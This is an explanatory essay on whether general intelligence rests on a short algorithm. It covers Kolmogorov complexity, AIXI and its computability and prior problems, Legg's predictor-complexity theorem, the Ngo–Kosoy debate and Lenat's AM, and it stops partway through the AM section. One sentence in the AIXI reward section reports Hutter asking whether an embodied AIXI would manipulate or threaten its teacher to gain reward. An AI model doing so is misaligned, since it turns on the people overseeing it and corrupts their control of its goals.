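# Does general intelligence have a short algorithm, or does it depend on context throughout?

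## What it would mean for general intelligence to have a short algorithm

General intelligence is the ability to learn and reach goals efficiently across many kinds of task. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science have disagreed for decades about what it depends on. Some expect a small set of general learning principles that a person could write down in a few pages. Others expect a large collection of specialised parts, or doubt that anyone could write general intelligence down at all, because what counts as doing well changes with the situation. The same disagreement arises over whether short rules could produce new mathematical results that mathematicians would want.

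Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and prominent defender of the view that intelligence rests on a few principles, defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" in a blog post of that title on 28 October 2008. To optimise is to steer events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Optimisation is cross-domain if it still works when the kind of problem changes. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, and neither can learn to do the other's work, but a person can learn to do either by watching. Because enough brute force can solve many problems, Yudkowsky measures efficiency by dividing a system's optimising power by the resources it needs, or by the amount of optimisation that went into building it.

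This definition leaves open whether the machinery that produces intelligence is simple. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have very little in common, but both count as engines because of the work they do. So someone who thinks intelligence is many separate tricks can also accept the definition.

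### Who expects what

The argument that general intelligence rests on a few principles starts from people's ability to do things their ancestors never did. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that our genes cannot hold the knowledge of how to build a moon rocket, since no distant ancestor ever had to work with one. People must have inherited an ability to learn about things they were not born understanding. It would be odd if evolution had supplied separate equipment for rockets, submarines and algebra, so it is natural to suspect one ability behind them all. They also admit that no mature formal theory of generality exists.

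John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, expected a theory of general intelligence to look like physics. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, quote his guess that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. They ask whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles or have to be a conglomerate of special cases, and they lean weakly towards simple principles. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, leans the same way, but mainly on the grounds that optimists make more discoveries than pessimists, which may be a good way to choose a research project but isn't evidence about intelligence.

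Salamon and colleagues contrast McCarthy with the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who see the human mind as a Swiss army knife of solutions that evolution added one at a time. The best argument for this side is that time, energy and memory are limited, and a tool that fits one job closely will usually beat a tool that has to fit every other job as well. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that humans seem general to other humans because nobody perceives their own blind spots.

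Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe a more radical position, intelligence pluralism, in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Their realist believes that one universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that one could rank animals and machines by how closely they approach it. Their pluralist denies all three claims and holds that a capacity makes sense only within the surroundings that shaped it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends a related view, that having general intelligence just means succeeding at many different goals in many different settings, not having a unified capacity. Mixed positions are possible. A researcher can believe in a universal process and still test systems one domain at a time because there is no usable universal measure. Pluralism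 also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes among them.

### Three things "compact" can mean

A compact algorithm is one with a short description that works across domains. But people who argue about compactness are often measuring different things.

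One measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed reference computer. A string of a million digits in which 0 and 1 alternate has very low complexity, because the twenty-character program `print("01" * 500000)` produces it. A string of a million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program that saves more than k bits. Fewer than one string in a million, for example, can be shortened by more than twenty bits. The first million digits of π look as patternless as the coin tosses, but a short program computes them.

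Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores its running time. Salamon and colleagues note that some fully general learning algorithms fit easily in 100 lines of Python. Given unlimited computing power and ever more data, these algorithms eventually predict any source at least as well as any other computable predictor. So if "short" refers only to program length, regardless of efficiency, the answer is already yes. This doesn't establish whether an equally general program could be short and also run on a real computer.

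A different measure is whether the method is made up of narrower ones. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* (DragonGod, 2022), a LessWrong post, uses "compact" to mean roughly "non-composite". On the compact hypothesis, some algorithms optimise efficiently across real-world problems without being assemblies of narrower algorithms. On the ensemble hypothesis, no such algorithm exists, or any that does is hopelessly inefficient or not general enough to matter, and general ability comes from combining many narrow problem-solvers. A short program may not be compact in this sense. DragonGod puts AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by a single formula, in this category, presumably because it weighs every possible program, including narrow ones.

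The remaining sense concerns learning. A system's learning rule is the procedure by which it changes with experience, and its learned content is the knowledge, skills and habits it acquires by applying that rule. The rule can be short even if the content is enormous.

Suppose a program of some thirty lines reads sentences in English alongside their German translations and keeps count of which words turn up together. Feed it a few million sentence pairs and it will build a crude dictionary with perhaps a hundred thousand entries. The program takes up a kilobyte or so and the dictionary several megabytes. No principle tells you that "dog" goes with "Hund", and so no short program could print the dictionary without having seen the texts. Salamon and colleagues use a telephone directory to make the same point: no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book produces the second half.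 In symbols, with K for Kolmogorov complexity,

K(dictionary) ≤ K(program) + K(texts) + a small overhead,

and nearly all of the bulk comes from the texts. Is this system compact? Its learning rule is. Its finished dictionary is not, and the dictionary is also an ensemble in DragonGod's sense, a heap of entries each good for one word. Yet a single method made every one of them.

The same machine can therefore have both an ensemble of narrow skills and a short learning rule. A commenter on DragonGod's post made this objection, proposing three kinds of agent instead of the post's two: one that applies a single process to everything, one that builds special-purpose processes as it needs them, and one that can use only the processes it already has. DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly meant to describe the agent that builds its own. Read that way, the hypothesis leaves open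 whether the procedure for building narrow skills is short, which is what someone in McCarthy's position most wants to know.

### Two claims about context

"It depends on the context" can likewise mean two things, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that the method has to vary with the domain. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in what direction they have walked. This method would do badly in a forest, where an animal can steer by landmarks and has to get round obstacles. A realist can answer that both methods approximate a solution to one abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A defender of short learning rules can answer more easily that the same rule produces different methods in different domains. That chemists and chess players think differently is therefore little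 evidence against a short learning rule. A stronger objection would have to show that learning itself must work differently from field to field, or must keep changing without end.

Kaarel (2025), in *An Advent of Thought*, argues for something close to that. Kaarel calls an endeavour infinite if, after any finite amount of progress, more remains to be done than has been done so far, and takes mathematics to be one. In *infinitude spreads*, the second note of the series, Kaarel claims that whenever an endeavour is infinite, the question of how one should do it is infinite too. There would then be no finished account of how to do mathematics, only better and better ones. (A footnote concedes that this may hold only typically, and that it depends on how one measures progress.)

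The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on *An Advent of Thought*, grants that the supply of concepts and thinking strategies is endless but denies that this matters much. He argues that a finite learning algorithm, which the genome builds into the brain, can find all of them. Byrnes accepts that no setting of such an algorithm is best everywhere. For example, if a learner has twice seen A followed by B and then C, how strongly it should expect C the next time depends on how regular its surroundings are. But a wide range of settings will learn, some faster than others, and Byrnes thinks the differences in speed are unimportant. Another commenter fairly objected that people often talk about the brain's learning algorithm but nobody has ever written it out. Byrnes's position has the same structure as the dictionary program, but it lacks the equivalent of that program's thirty lines.

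The other claim about context is that the success criterion, the test of whether an output is right, useful or good, changes with the situation and that nobody can state it in advance. Pluralists say this even of the ants. In their view, "path planning" is a description that an outside observer imposes on the behaviour, and an ant and a human in different surroundings are not solving the same problem.

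This claim looks wrong for prediction. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has an 80 per cent chance. If the score is the probability given to what happens, the forecaster averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by saying 80 per cent and 0.8 by saying 100 per cent, so the score rewards exaggeration. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the forecaster does best by saying 80 per cent, and saying 100 per cent risks an infinite penalty. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the logarithm is the only rule rewarding honesty that also gives the same total whether one treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. The same rule applies unchanged to share prices or to the next word on a page.

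Steering has no single standard of success, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress. If Alice loves pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple while Bob prefers the reverse, a pineapple pizza is a failure for one and a success for the other. General intelligence could still have a short algorithm, because the goal can be an input. A driving instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go. The idea runs into trouble when nobody can supply the goal, because people find out what they want only as they work towards it.

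### Why new mathematics is a hard test

The two kinds of criterion are easier to separate in mathematics than in most subjects. Software can check each step of a formal proof without reference to anyone's purposes, but whether the theorem was worth proving depends on those purposes.

In principle, a short program can produce every provable theorem of a formal system. It runs through all strings of symbols in order of length, discards those that are not valid proofs, and prints the conclusions of the rest. It would eventually print theorems no mathematician has thought of. But the program is useless, because an alphabet of twenty symbols gives about 10³⁹ strings of length thirty, and most of the valid proofs will establish trivialities, such as longer restatements of 0 = 0. A much faster program would only print the trivialities sooner. The program also needs a way to choose among theorems,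 which requires a standard of interestingness, the value that a result or concept has for those who might use or study it, apart from whether it is true.

The standard for what is interesting seems to change. Mateusz Bagiński, also commenting on Kaarel's essay, pictures mathematics as an endless landscape in which a thinker's taste makes certain places look interesting. Reaching one of them changes what looks interesting next, and may change the landscape too, as when mathematicians discovered new geometries by dropping Euclid's fifth postulate. Kaarel goes further and lists "which criteria determine whether concepts are good?" among the questions that a continually improving mind will keep reopening. If that is right, no fixed formula for interestingness would work for long.

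A short learning rule might still work. Mathematicians acquire their taste, and a program might learn it from their writing, much as the dictionary program learns vocabulary. It is harder to say whether taste learned from past mathematics would still be good at the next step, when the standard is due to change. Proving an existing conjecture doesn't test this, because the person who posed it has already chosen what is worth proving.

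### What hangs on the answer

How fast AI could improve depends partly on how far progress in one domain carries over to others, which was part of what Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008. If intelligence follows from simple principles, Salamon and colleagues expect a conceptual breakthrough to produce human-level AI with little warning. In that case, they also expect AI to keep improving rather suddenly, because a machine that understood the principles could design its successors. The same simplicity might let people understand such systems well enough to make them demonstrably safe. If intelligence is a collection of special cases, they expect gradual progress and opaque machines that no one can prove much about.

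DragonGod reaches a similar conclusion from economics, arguing that in many domains the value of each further gain in predictive accuracy falls exponentially. If the first unit of effort in a domain returns 1, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on, the total never exceeds 2. On the ensemble hypothesis, an investor faces that ceiling separately in every domain and pays the full cost of learning each. Investors would do better to put their money elsewhere, such as into energy, and strongly superhuman intelligence might never appear because it would be unprofitable, even though it was possible. On the compact hypothesis, one improvement raises accuracy in every domain, including those nobody has worked on yet, which DragonGod thinks would make compounding returns probable.

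Paying off in many domains at once isn't enough to make returns compound. If a single effort pays off in ten domains, the ceiling in the example rises from 2 to 20, but returns are still capped. For returns to compound, new domains would have to keep opening up, or gains would have to make further gains easier, as they might if the AI were doing AI research. DragonGod calls the whole post "exploratory and unconfident" and limits the exponential decline to cases where people use predictions as they would use bets, for example by selling insurance. In a contest where the winner takes most of the prize, a little more accuracy can be worth a great deal. DragonGod also notes that prediction is only one of several mental abilities, and that returns to the others may not diminish at all.

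Readers of the post found further gaps. One argued that the payoff from a bet depends on how much better you are than the people you bet against, so returns would climb steeply as a machine approached human ability and flatten out only above it. Another asked why an AI that can run many copies of itself should not learn all the domains in parallel. The commenter who had proposed three kinds of agent pointed out that an ensemble can also improve in all domains if the process that builds its narrow skills improves. DragonGod accepted that this was possible but held that such an improvement mostly helps the system learn new domains faster, and does not make it more accurate in all the domains it already knows. The practical difference may be small for a machine that can study many subjects at once, and DragonGod does not estimate it.

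## AIXI, a general agent defined by one formula

AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its definition fits on one line, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains it symbol by symbol. AIXI combines a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with a rule for choosing actions.

### Predicting with every possible program

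Solomonoff wanted to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s without knowing where the string comes from. He treated every program that could have printed the string as a hypothesis and gave each one a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 15-bit program gets 1/32,768, so the shorter one starts out 32 times as likely. Each weight is also the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

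The method learns by discarding programs that don't match the data. Suppose a 10-bit program prints 0101010… for ever, while a 15-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. After the first six digits, both programs still fit, and the odds still favour the shorter one by 32 to 1. If these were the only candidates, the method would predict a 0 next with probability 32/33, or about 97 per cent. If the seventh digit turns out to be a 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight. The full method does the same with infinitely many programs.

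The forecaster learns quickly. Suppose it always predicts the digit that has more of the surviving weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, at least half of that weight was behind the wrong digit and is eliminated. The program that produces the string is never eliminated, and if it is 15 bits long, its weight is 2⁻¹⁵. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 2⁻¹⁵, so it can halve at most fifteen times, and the forecaster makes at most fifteen mistakes in total. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

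### From predicting to acting

An agent has to deal with surroundings that respond to what it does. In Hutter's set-up, agent and environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a number rₖ, the reward. A hypothesis is now a program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. AIXI weights these programs by length as before, discards the ones that contradict its history, and picks the action that promises the most reward on average over those that remain:

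aₖ := arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The curly brackets show what each operation ranges over. It helps to read the formula from the right:

- q is a program that might be the environment, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight.
- U is the reference computer. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what q puts out when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₘ, and the last sum adds up the weights of all programs whose output matches a given history.
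- rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward from now until m, the last cycle of the agent's life.
- Each Σ over an observation and reward averages over what the environment might do next, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best action. They alternate because the agent and the environment do.
- arg max means "the action that gives the maximum".

For example, suppose an agent has two levers and two hypotheses about its environment. In the 10-bit environment, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the 15-bit environment, the left lever gives 1 and the right lever gives 10. With only one press remaining, the expected reward is 1 for left and 10/33, or about 0.3, for right, so the agent presses left. With 100 presses remaining, pressing left every time has an expected reward of 100. Trying the right lever once and then keeping to whichever is better has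 an expected reward of (32 × 99 + 1 × 1,000)/33, or about 126, so the agent tries the right lever. It does the same whenever it has at least four presses left. The agent explores without being told to, because it has enough time to use what it learns.

Hutter's case for a short theory of intelligence rests on examples of this kind. The formula includes planning and exploration, and Hutter expects logic, creativity and most other signs of intelligence to emerge from it, much as repeating the step z → z² + c produces an endlessly detailed fractal. Hutter grants that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy and claims only that ideal rational behaviour has a simple description. Most of the emergence is conjecture. For instance, Hutter had no proof that AIXI learns to reason logically when that brings reward, but wanted to see one.

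### Scoring an agent with the same weights

The weights that AIXI uses to choose actions can also score other agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and arrived at

Υ(π) := Σ{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here Υ (capital upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of those environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 30.

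Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess against Garry Kasparov, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A much simpler program scores higher. It keeps a table of which action followed which observation and what reward came next, then takes the action that looks best nine times in ten and a random action the tenth time. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

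Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Another objection is that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong test for a system that has to work in ours.

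### What it takes to run AIXI

No computer can run AIXI. Deciding which programs to discard requires determining what each one prints, but a program that has printed nothing for a while may still print another digit or may never print again. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell these cases apart.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, although Hutter had described it that way in 2012. An agent is limit-computable if some algorithm, given more and more time, eventually settles on the right action, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. When two actions are almost equally good, improving the estimates of their value can keep changing which one ranks higher. But an agent that accepts any action within some small margin of the best is limit-computable.

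A version called AIXItl runs in finite time because it considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each at most t steps. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, puts its computing time on the order of t·2ˡ. With a limit of 100 bits, far too short for most useful software, that is about 10³⁰ times t, and every further bit doubles it. Under Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient optimisation, such an agent would have almost no intelligence.

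Some approximations to AIXI need less computation. One replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models and samples possible futures instead of working through them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules. Hutter considered this a practical breakthrough in 2012, but it did not lead to today's systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, acknowledges that AIXI theory is not the main driver of modern AI. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that there is also a problem of principle, because different computable approximations to Solomonoff's method do not always converge with one another. Anyone who has to use an approximation therefore loses the agreement that made the original method attractive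 as a universal standard.

### Where the reward comes from

AIXI's only goal is to collect reward, which comes from outside as part of what the agent perceives. Hutter intended the reward to come from outside. In the 2003 exposition, humans eventually serve as the environment and want to dictate to the agent what is good and bad. Legg and Hutter likewise leave the goal to the agent's environment.

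AIXI takes its success criterion as an input, so it can't show whether such a criterion is always available. If it were rewarded for the theorems it prints, it would learn to print theorems that earn reward, but someone would still have to decide which theorems those are. Hutter also asks whether an AIXI in a robot body would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward signal with a more general utility function, which assigns values to whole histories of actions and observations. This widens the range of goals the theory can express, but someone still has to choose the function.

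### The choice of reference computer

The formula also requires a choice of computer, represented by the symbol U. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so this choice affects the weights.

The choice of computer has a limited effect on prediction. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a fixed program that translates between them. Switching computers therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to the complexity of every string and to the limit on mistakes. That limit can still be loose, since a 10,000-bit interpreter allows up to 10,000 more mistakes, which is a lot when data is finite. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also defends the method, by proving that a rival predictor can outdo an idealised version of it only to the extent that the rival had information about the data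 built in beforehand.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee carries over to AIXI. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, deters the agent from trying anything new. Suppose the two-lever example has a third environment, in which the left lever gives a reward of 1 but a single press of the right lever ends all reward forever. On a suitably chosen reference computer, this environment has as much weight as the other two together. With 100 presses remaining, trying the right lever is now worth half of 126, or 63, while staying on the left is worth 100, so the agent stays on the left. Pressing left gives 1 in all three environments, so the agent's observations never change the weights, and it never learns that pressing right would not have ended the reward.

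The theorem applies to any computable way of behaving, not just the one in the example. Some choice of weights makes AIXI stick to that behavior as long as the expected reward does not fall below a threshold, which can be arbitrarily small. For example, an agent that earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly could forever follow a dogma that gets only every third digit right, and so do worse than it would by flipping a coin. Leike's later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl from acting at all.

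Prediction doesn't have this problem because a forecaster sees the next digit whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Even with a bad prior, AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions correctly, but it may never learn that other actions would have earned more reward.

The result also undermines the Legg–Hutter score, which uses the same weights. If one computer defines the score and another defines AIXI, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. With a suitable computer, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Hutter thereby withdraws much of what he had claimed for AIXI three years earlier.

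The bad computers are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But the bad computers remain a concern for anyone who expects a short theory, because nobody has managed to say what a natural computer is. Requiring a short interpreter between the computer in question and some standard computer only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. One attempt looked for the computers that others imitate most easily on average, and failed because the average it needed does not exist.

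Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than the formula prescribes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, using its current weights, and acts for a while as if it were true. With enough added exploration, an agent eventually does well, in a weak sense, whatever the reference computer. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right standard, because it requires actions that the agent itself expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also object that an agent can meet it by entering a trap where nothing it does matters any more.

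So AIXI's formula is incomplete without a choice of reference computer, and choosing well requires knowing something about the world in which the agent will live. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest that the remedy may be to train a predictor on as much interesting data as possible. This would mean learning the prior from experience rather than deriving it from first principles.

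### Why a powerful predictor has to be complex

No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's method, and there are limits to how short and general a computable alternative can be. Shane Legg, then a doctoral student with Hutter and later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved this in 2006 in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time and memory it uses. He showed that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. In symbols, K(p) > n − c, where p is the predictor and c is a constant that does not depend on n.

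The proof works for any computable predictor. A program can run the predictor, print the opposite of the digit it predicts, feed the printed digit back to it, and repeat this forever. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. Yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that prints it is the predictor plus a few extra lines. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the extra lines take 50, the predictor fails on a sequence of complexity at most 1,050 bits, so it can't be one that learns every sequence up to that complexity. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help, since the program can print whichever digit the predictor assigns the lower probability.

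Legg also showed that about n bits are enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the digits so far. The difficulty is knowing when to give up on programs that have stopped printing, so Legg builds in the number of these programs that print forever. This number takes up nearly all of the n bits, and the predictor could not learn it from the sequence, however many digits it saw.

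The theorem is compatible with a short learning rule that becomes powerful by absorbing data. In the same paper, Legg constructs one short predictor, of fixed size, that learns every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows the first one that fits. By the 300th digit, this limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Only sequences that nobody could compute in practice therefore require a long predictor. For data that any realistic process could generate, a short rule is enough if computing time is unlimited.

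Legg's argument has more force when computing time is limited. The same proof works for measures of complexity that count running time, because flipping a digit takes almost no time. However fast and clever a practical predictor is, some sequence only slightly harder to compute than its own predictions will defeat it completely. But such a sequence has to contain something equivalent to a copy of the predictor, and the weather doesn't contain one. No fixed method of prediction is safe, though, against an opponent at rock, paper, scissors who has your program. The no-free-lunch theorem makes a related point about averages over all possible problems.

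Training the predictor on other material first, such as a library of text, makes the finished system more complex and so raises the limit that the theorem places on it. This training would not supply Legg's special number, but a system needs that number only for sequences nobody will meet. The theorem therefore rules out a short computable substitute for Solomonoff's method with the same guarantee. It leaves open whether a short rule can learn what people want learned with the resources they have.

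Legg also concluded that, beyond some level of complexity, no proof can establish that any particular predictor learns everything up to that level, even though such predictors exist. He put this level on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of computer and axioms. He expected the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

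Even if AIXI is sound mathematics, it may be of little help in understanding real minds. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued along these lines in a 2018 essay against what he called realism about rationality. Realists expect intelligence to resemble momentum, which obeys exact equations. Ngo thought it was more like evolutionary fitness, partly because human and animal minds are messy and so are neural networks. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can write down a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the whole animal and its whole environment. Ngo considered AIXI a brute-force approach and did not count it as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple and powerful description of biology.

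Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, disagreed with nearly all of this. She pointed out that biologists do study fitness with mathematical models, and that a field can have a clean theory even if its details are messy. There can be a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. A human brain, like Africa, is one arbitrary case among many, while a theory of intelligence would describe the whole range of possible minds. She places Solomonoff's method, AIXI and a theory of limited computing power in the foundation of such a theory. The account becomes messier as one adds a particular kind of computer, body and surroundings.

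Ngo answered that a theory at that level might be true but not very useful. The mathematics of evolution can be used to show that sexual reproduction speeds up adaptation, but it won't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy replied with the example of cryptography, which people practised for centuries as a craft. Theorists have since shown that the security of many different codes rests on a few shared assumptions, which gives far more confidence than trial and error could. I think cryptography is the better example, but people design cryptographic systems from scratch to suit the theory, and whether anyone will build AI that way is part of what Ngo and Kosoy were arguing about.

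A commenter sharpened Ngo's doubt with the example of multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). The school method is simple, the faster methods are more complicated, and the fastest are more complicated still. Algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, so we can infer little about a fast general agent from the existence of a simple, hopelessly slow one. Kosoy allowed that there might be an endless series of ever better and longer algorithms for intelligence, each very hard to find, but argued that a theory could still establish how intelligence depends on an algorithm's length and running time. That concedes a good deal, because such a theory could be short even if every efficient intelligent program is long.

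Abram Demski, who worked on the theory of agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum but denied that this counts against studying it, since biologists wanted a theory of evolution and fitness is part of one. Another participant objected that engineers can build one idea on another only when the underlying ideas are very precise. Logic gates support processors, which support programming languages and search engines, and the people who build search engines don't have to think about the gates. The objector doubted that any theory of rationality would be precise enough for real machine-learning systems to be built on it in this way. Demski accepted that this was closer to the real disagreement.

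By 2020 Ngo had restated his position, separating the question of how lawfully intelligence works from the question of whether it makes sense in the limit. He argued that one mind can be more intelligent than another without there being any such thing as perfect rationality, just as one animal can be fitter than another although "perfect fitness" means nothing. If so, AIXI is the wrong place to start, because it is an attempt to describe the limit. Demski partly agreed, but thought one could start from an ideal and work down towards agents with limited resources. Leike and Hutter's results give Ngo some support, since they found no satisfactory sense in which AIXI is the best possible agent regardless of the reference computer.

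In a published exchange in 2021, Ngo similarly challenged Yudkowsky to name non-trivial predictions that expected utility theory makes. In that theory, an agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Yudkowsky compared this kind of theory to thermodynamics, which lets a physicist reject a perpetual-motion machine without inspecting every gear. But physicists trust thermodynamics because of a long record of measurements that could have contradicted it and didn't, and Ngo was asking for a similar record for expected utility theory.

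It is hard to find behaviour that contradicts a theory of utility maximisation if we can choose the utilities afterwards. A man who walks in circles all day is maximising utility if he values walking in circles. AIXI has the same problem. Leike and Hutter proved that for an agent with a finite lifetime, any behaviour is the uniquely best one under some choice of the weights given to possible environments. The theory rules out behaviour only when someone limits the goals and weights in advance. For example, an animal that wants food and has ordinary expectations about where food is should not keep returning to an empty bowl. Most of that prediction comes from knowing about the animal.

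Hutter and Legg now make more modest claims for AIXI than Hutter did in 2012. In a paper with Genewein and other colleagues, they call it the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They also compare it with thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to build a modern engine. They see one promising link to practice. Training a very large model to predict text, scored by the logarithm of the probability it assigns, can be regarded as an approximation to Solomonoff's method that improves with scale. An agent would also need planning. They describe this argument as incomplete and inconclusive, and they think people may build superintelligent systems before anyone connects the theory to practice.

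## AM and EURISKO, written rules for inventing mathematics

AIXI would search for interesting theorems only if someone rewarded it for finding them. Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University in the 1970s, tried to write down what makes a piece of mathematics interesting. His thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program of that name that invented concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics by following a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM could not prove anything, but Lenat cared more about where ideas come from than about proofs. In his oral examination, *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search* (1976), he said that coming up with the definition of a prime number was much harder than using it to find some primes.

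### Concepts, rules and an agenda

AM started with 115 concepts, mostly kinds of collection, such as sets and lists, and operations on them, such as merging two sets. It had no concept of number. Lenat wanted only ideas that a mathematically sophisticated four-year-old would have. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for things such as its definition, examples, generalisations and analogies. One slot held a number rating the concept's worth. Lenat set the starting values by hand and admitted that they were ad hoc. Most other slots began empty, and AM worked entirely by filling them, which sometimes meant creating new concepts with empty slots.

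The program had 243 heuristics for doing this, each with a condition and an action. One had AM look for examples of a concept among the examples of any more general concept. Another made a new concept from the overlap between two concepts when some, but not most, examples of one were also examples of the other. A third proposed a more general version of a concept when AM found very few examples of it. For instance, two sets are rarely equal, so this rule led AM to weaken "equal" to "has the same length", which gave it a first version of number.

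AM kept its possible tasks on an agenda, which could hold hundreds of entries such as "fill in examples of primes". A heuristic that proposed a task had to include a reason with it. The reasons were English sentences that AM could compare but not interpret, so it ranked the tasks using numbers that came with the reasons. AM took the top task, ran the heuristics that applied to it, and then took the next. Tasks with better reasons also got more computing time.

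AM stored each heuristic with the most general concept it applied to, so that it could quickly find the heuristics for a task. A rule about operations, for example, also applied to every particular kind of operation.

### From divisors to prime numbers

Lenat published part of a session in *Example* (1980), a chapter about how AM discovered the primes. The excerpt starts just after AM has defined "divisors of", the operation that turns 6 into the set {1, 2, 3, 6}. AM first worked out 26 examples. It then applied a heuristic: if an operation turns members of A into members of B, and some members of B are extreme, collect the members of A that produce them. Here the extreme members of B were very small sets of divisors.

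AM found no numbers with 0 divisors and only one number, 1, with 1 divisor. It found 24 numbers with 2 divisors and 11 with 3, and made a new concept of each of these two groups. To look for a pattern among the numbers with 3 divisors, it picked one, 49, and found that it belonged to two other concepts, odd numbers and perfect squares. AM then checked the other ten numbers. All of them were perfect squares, but not all were odd.

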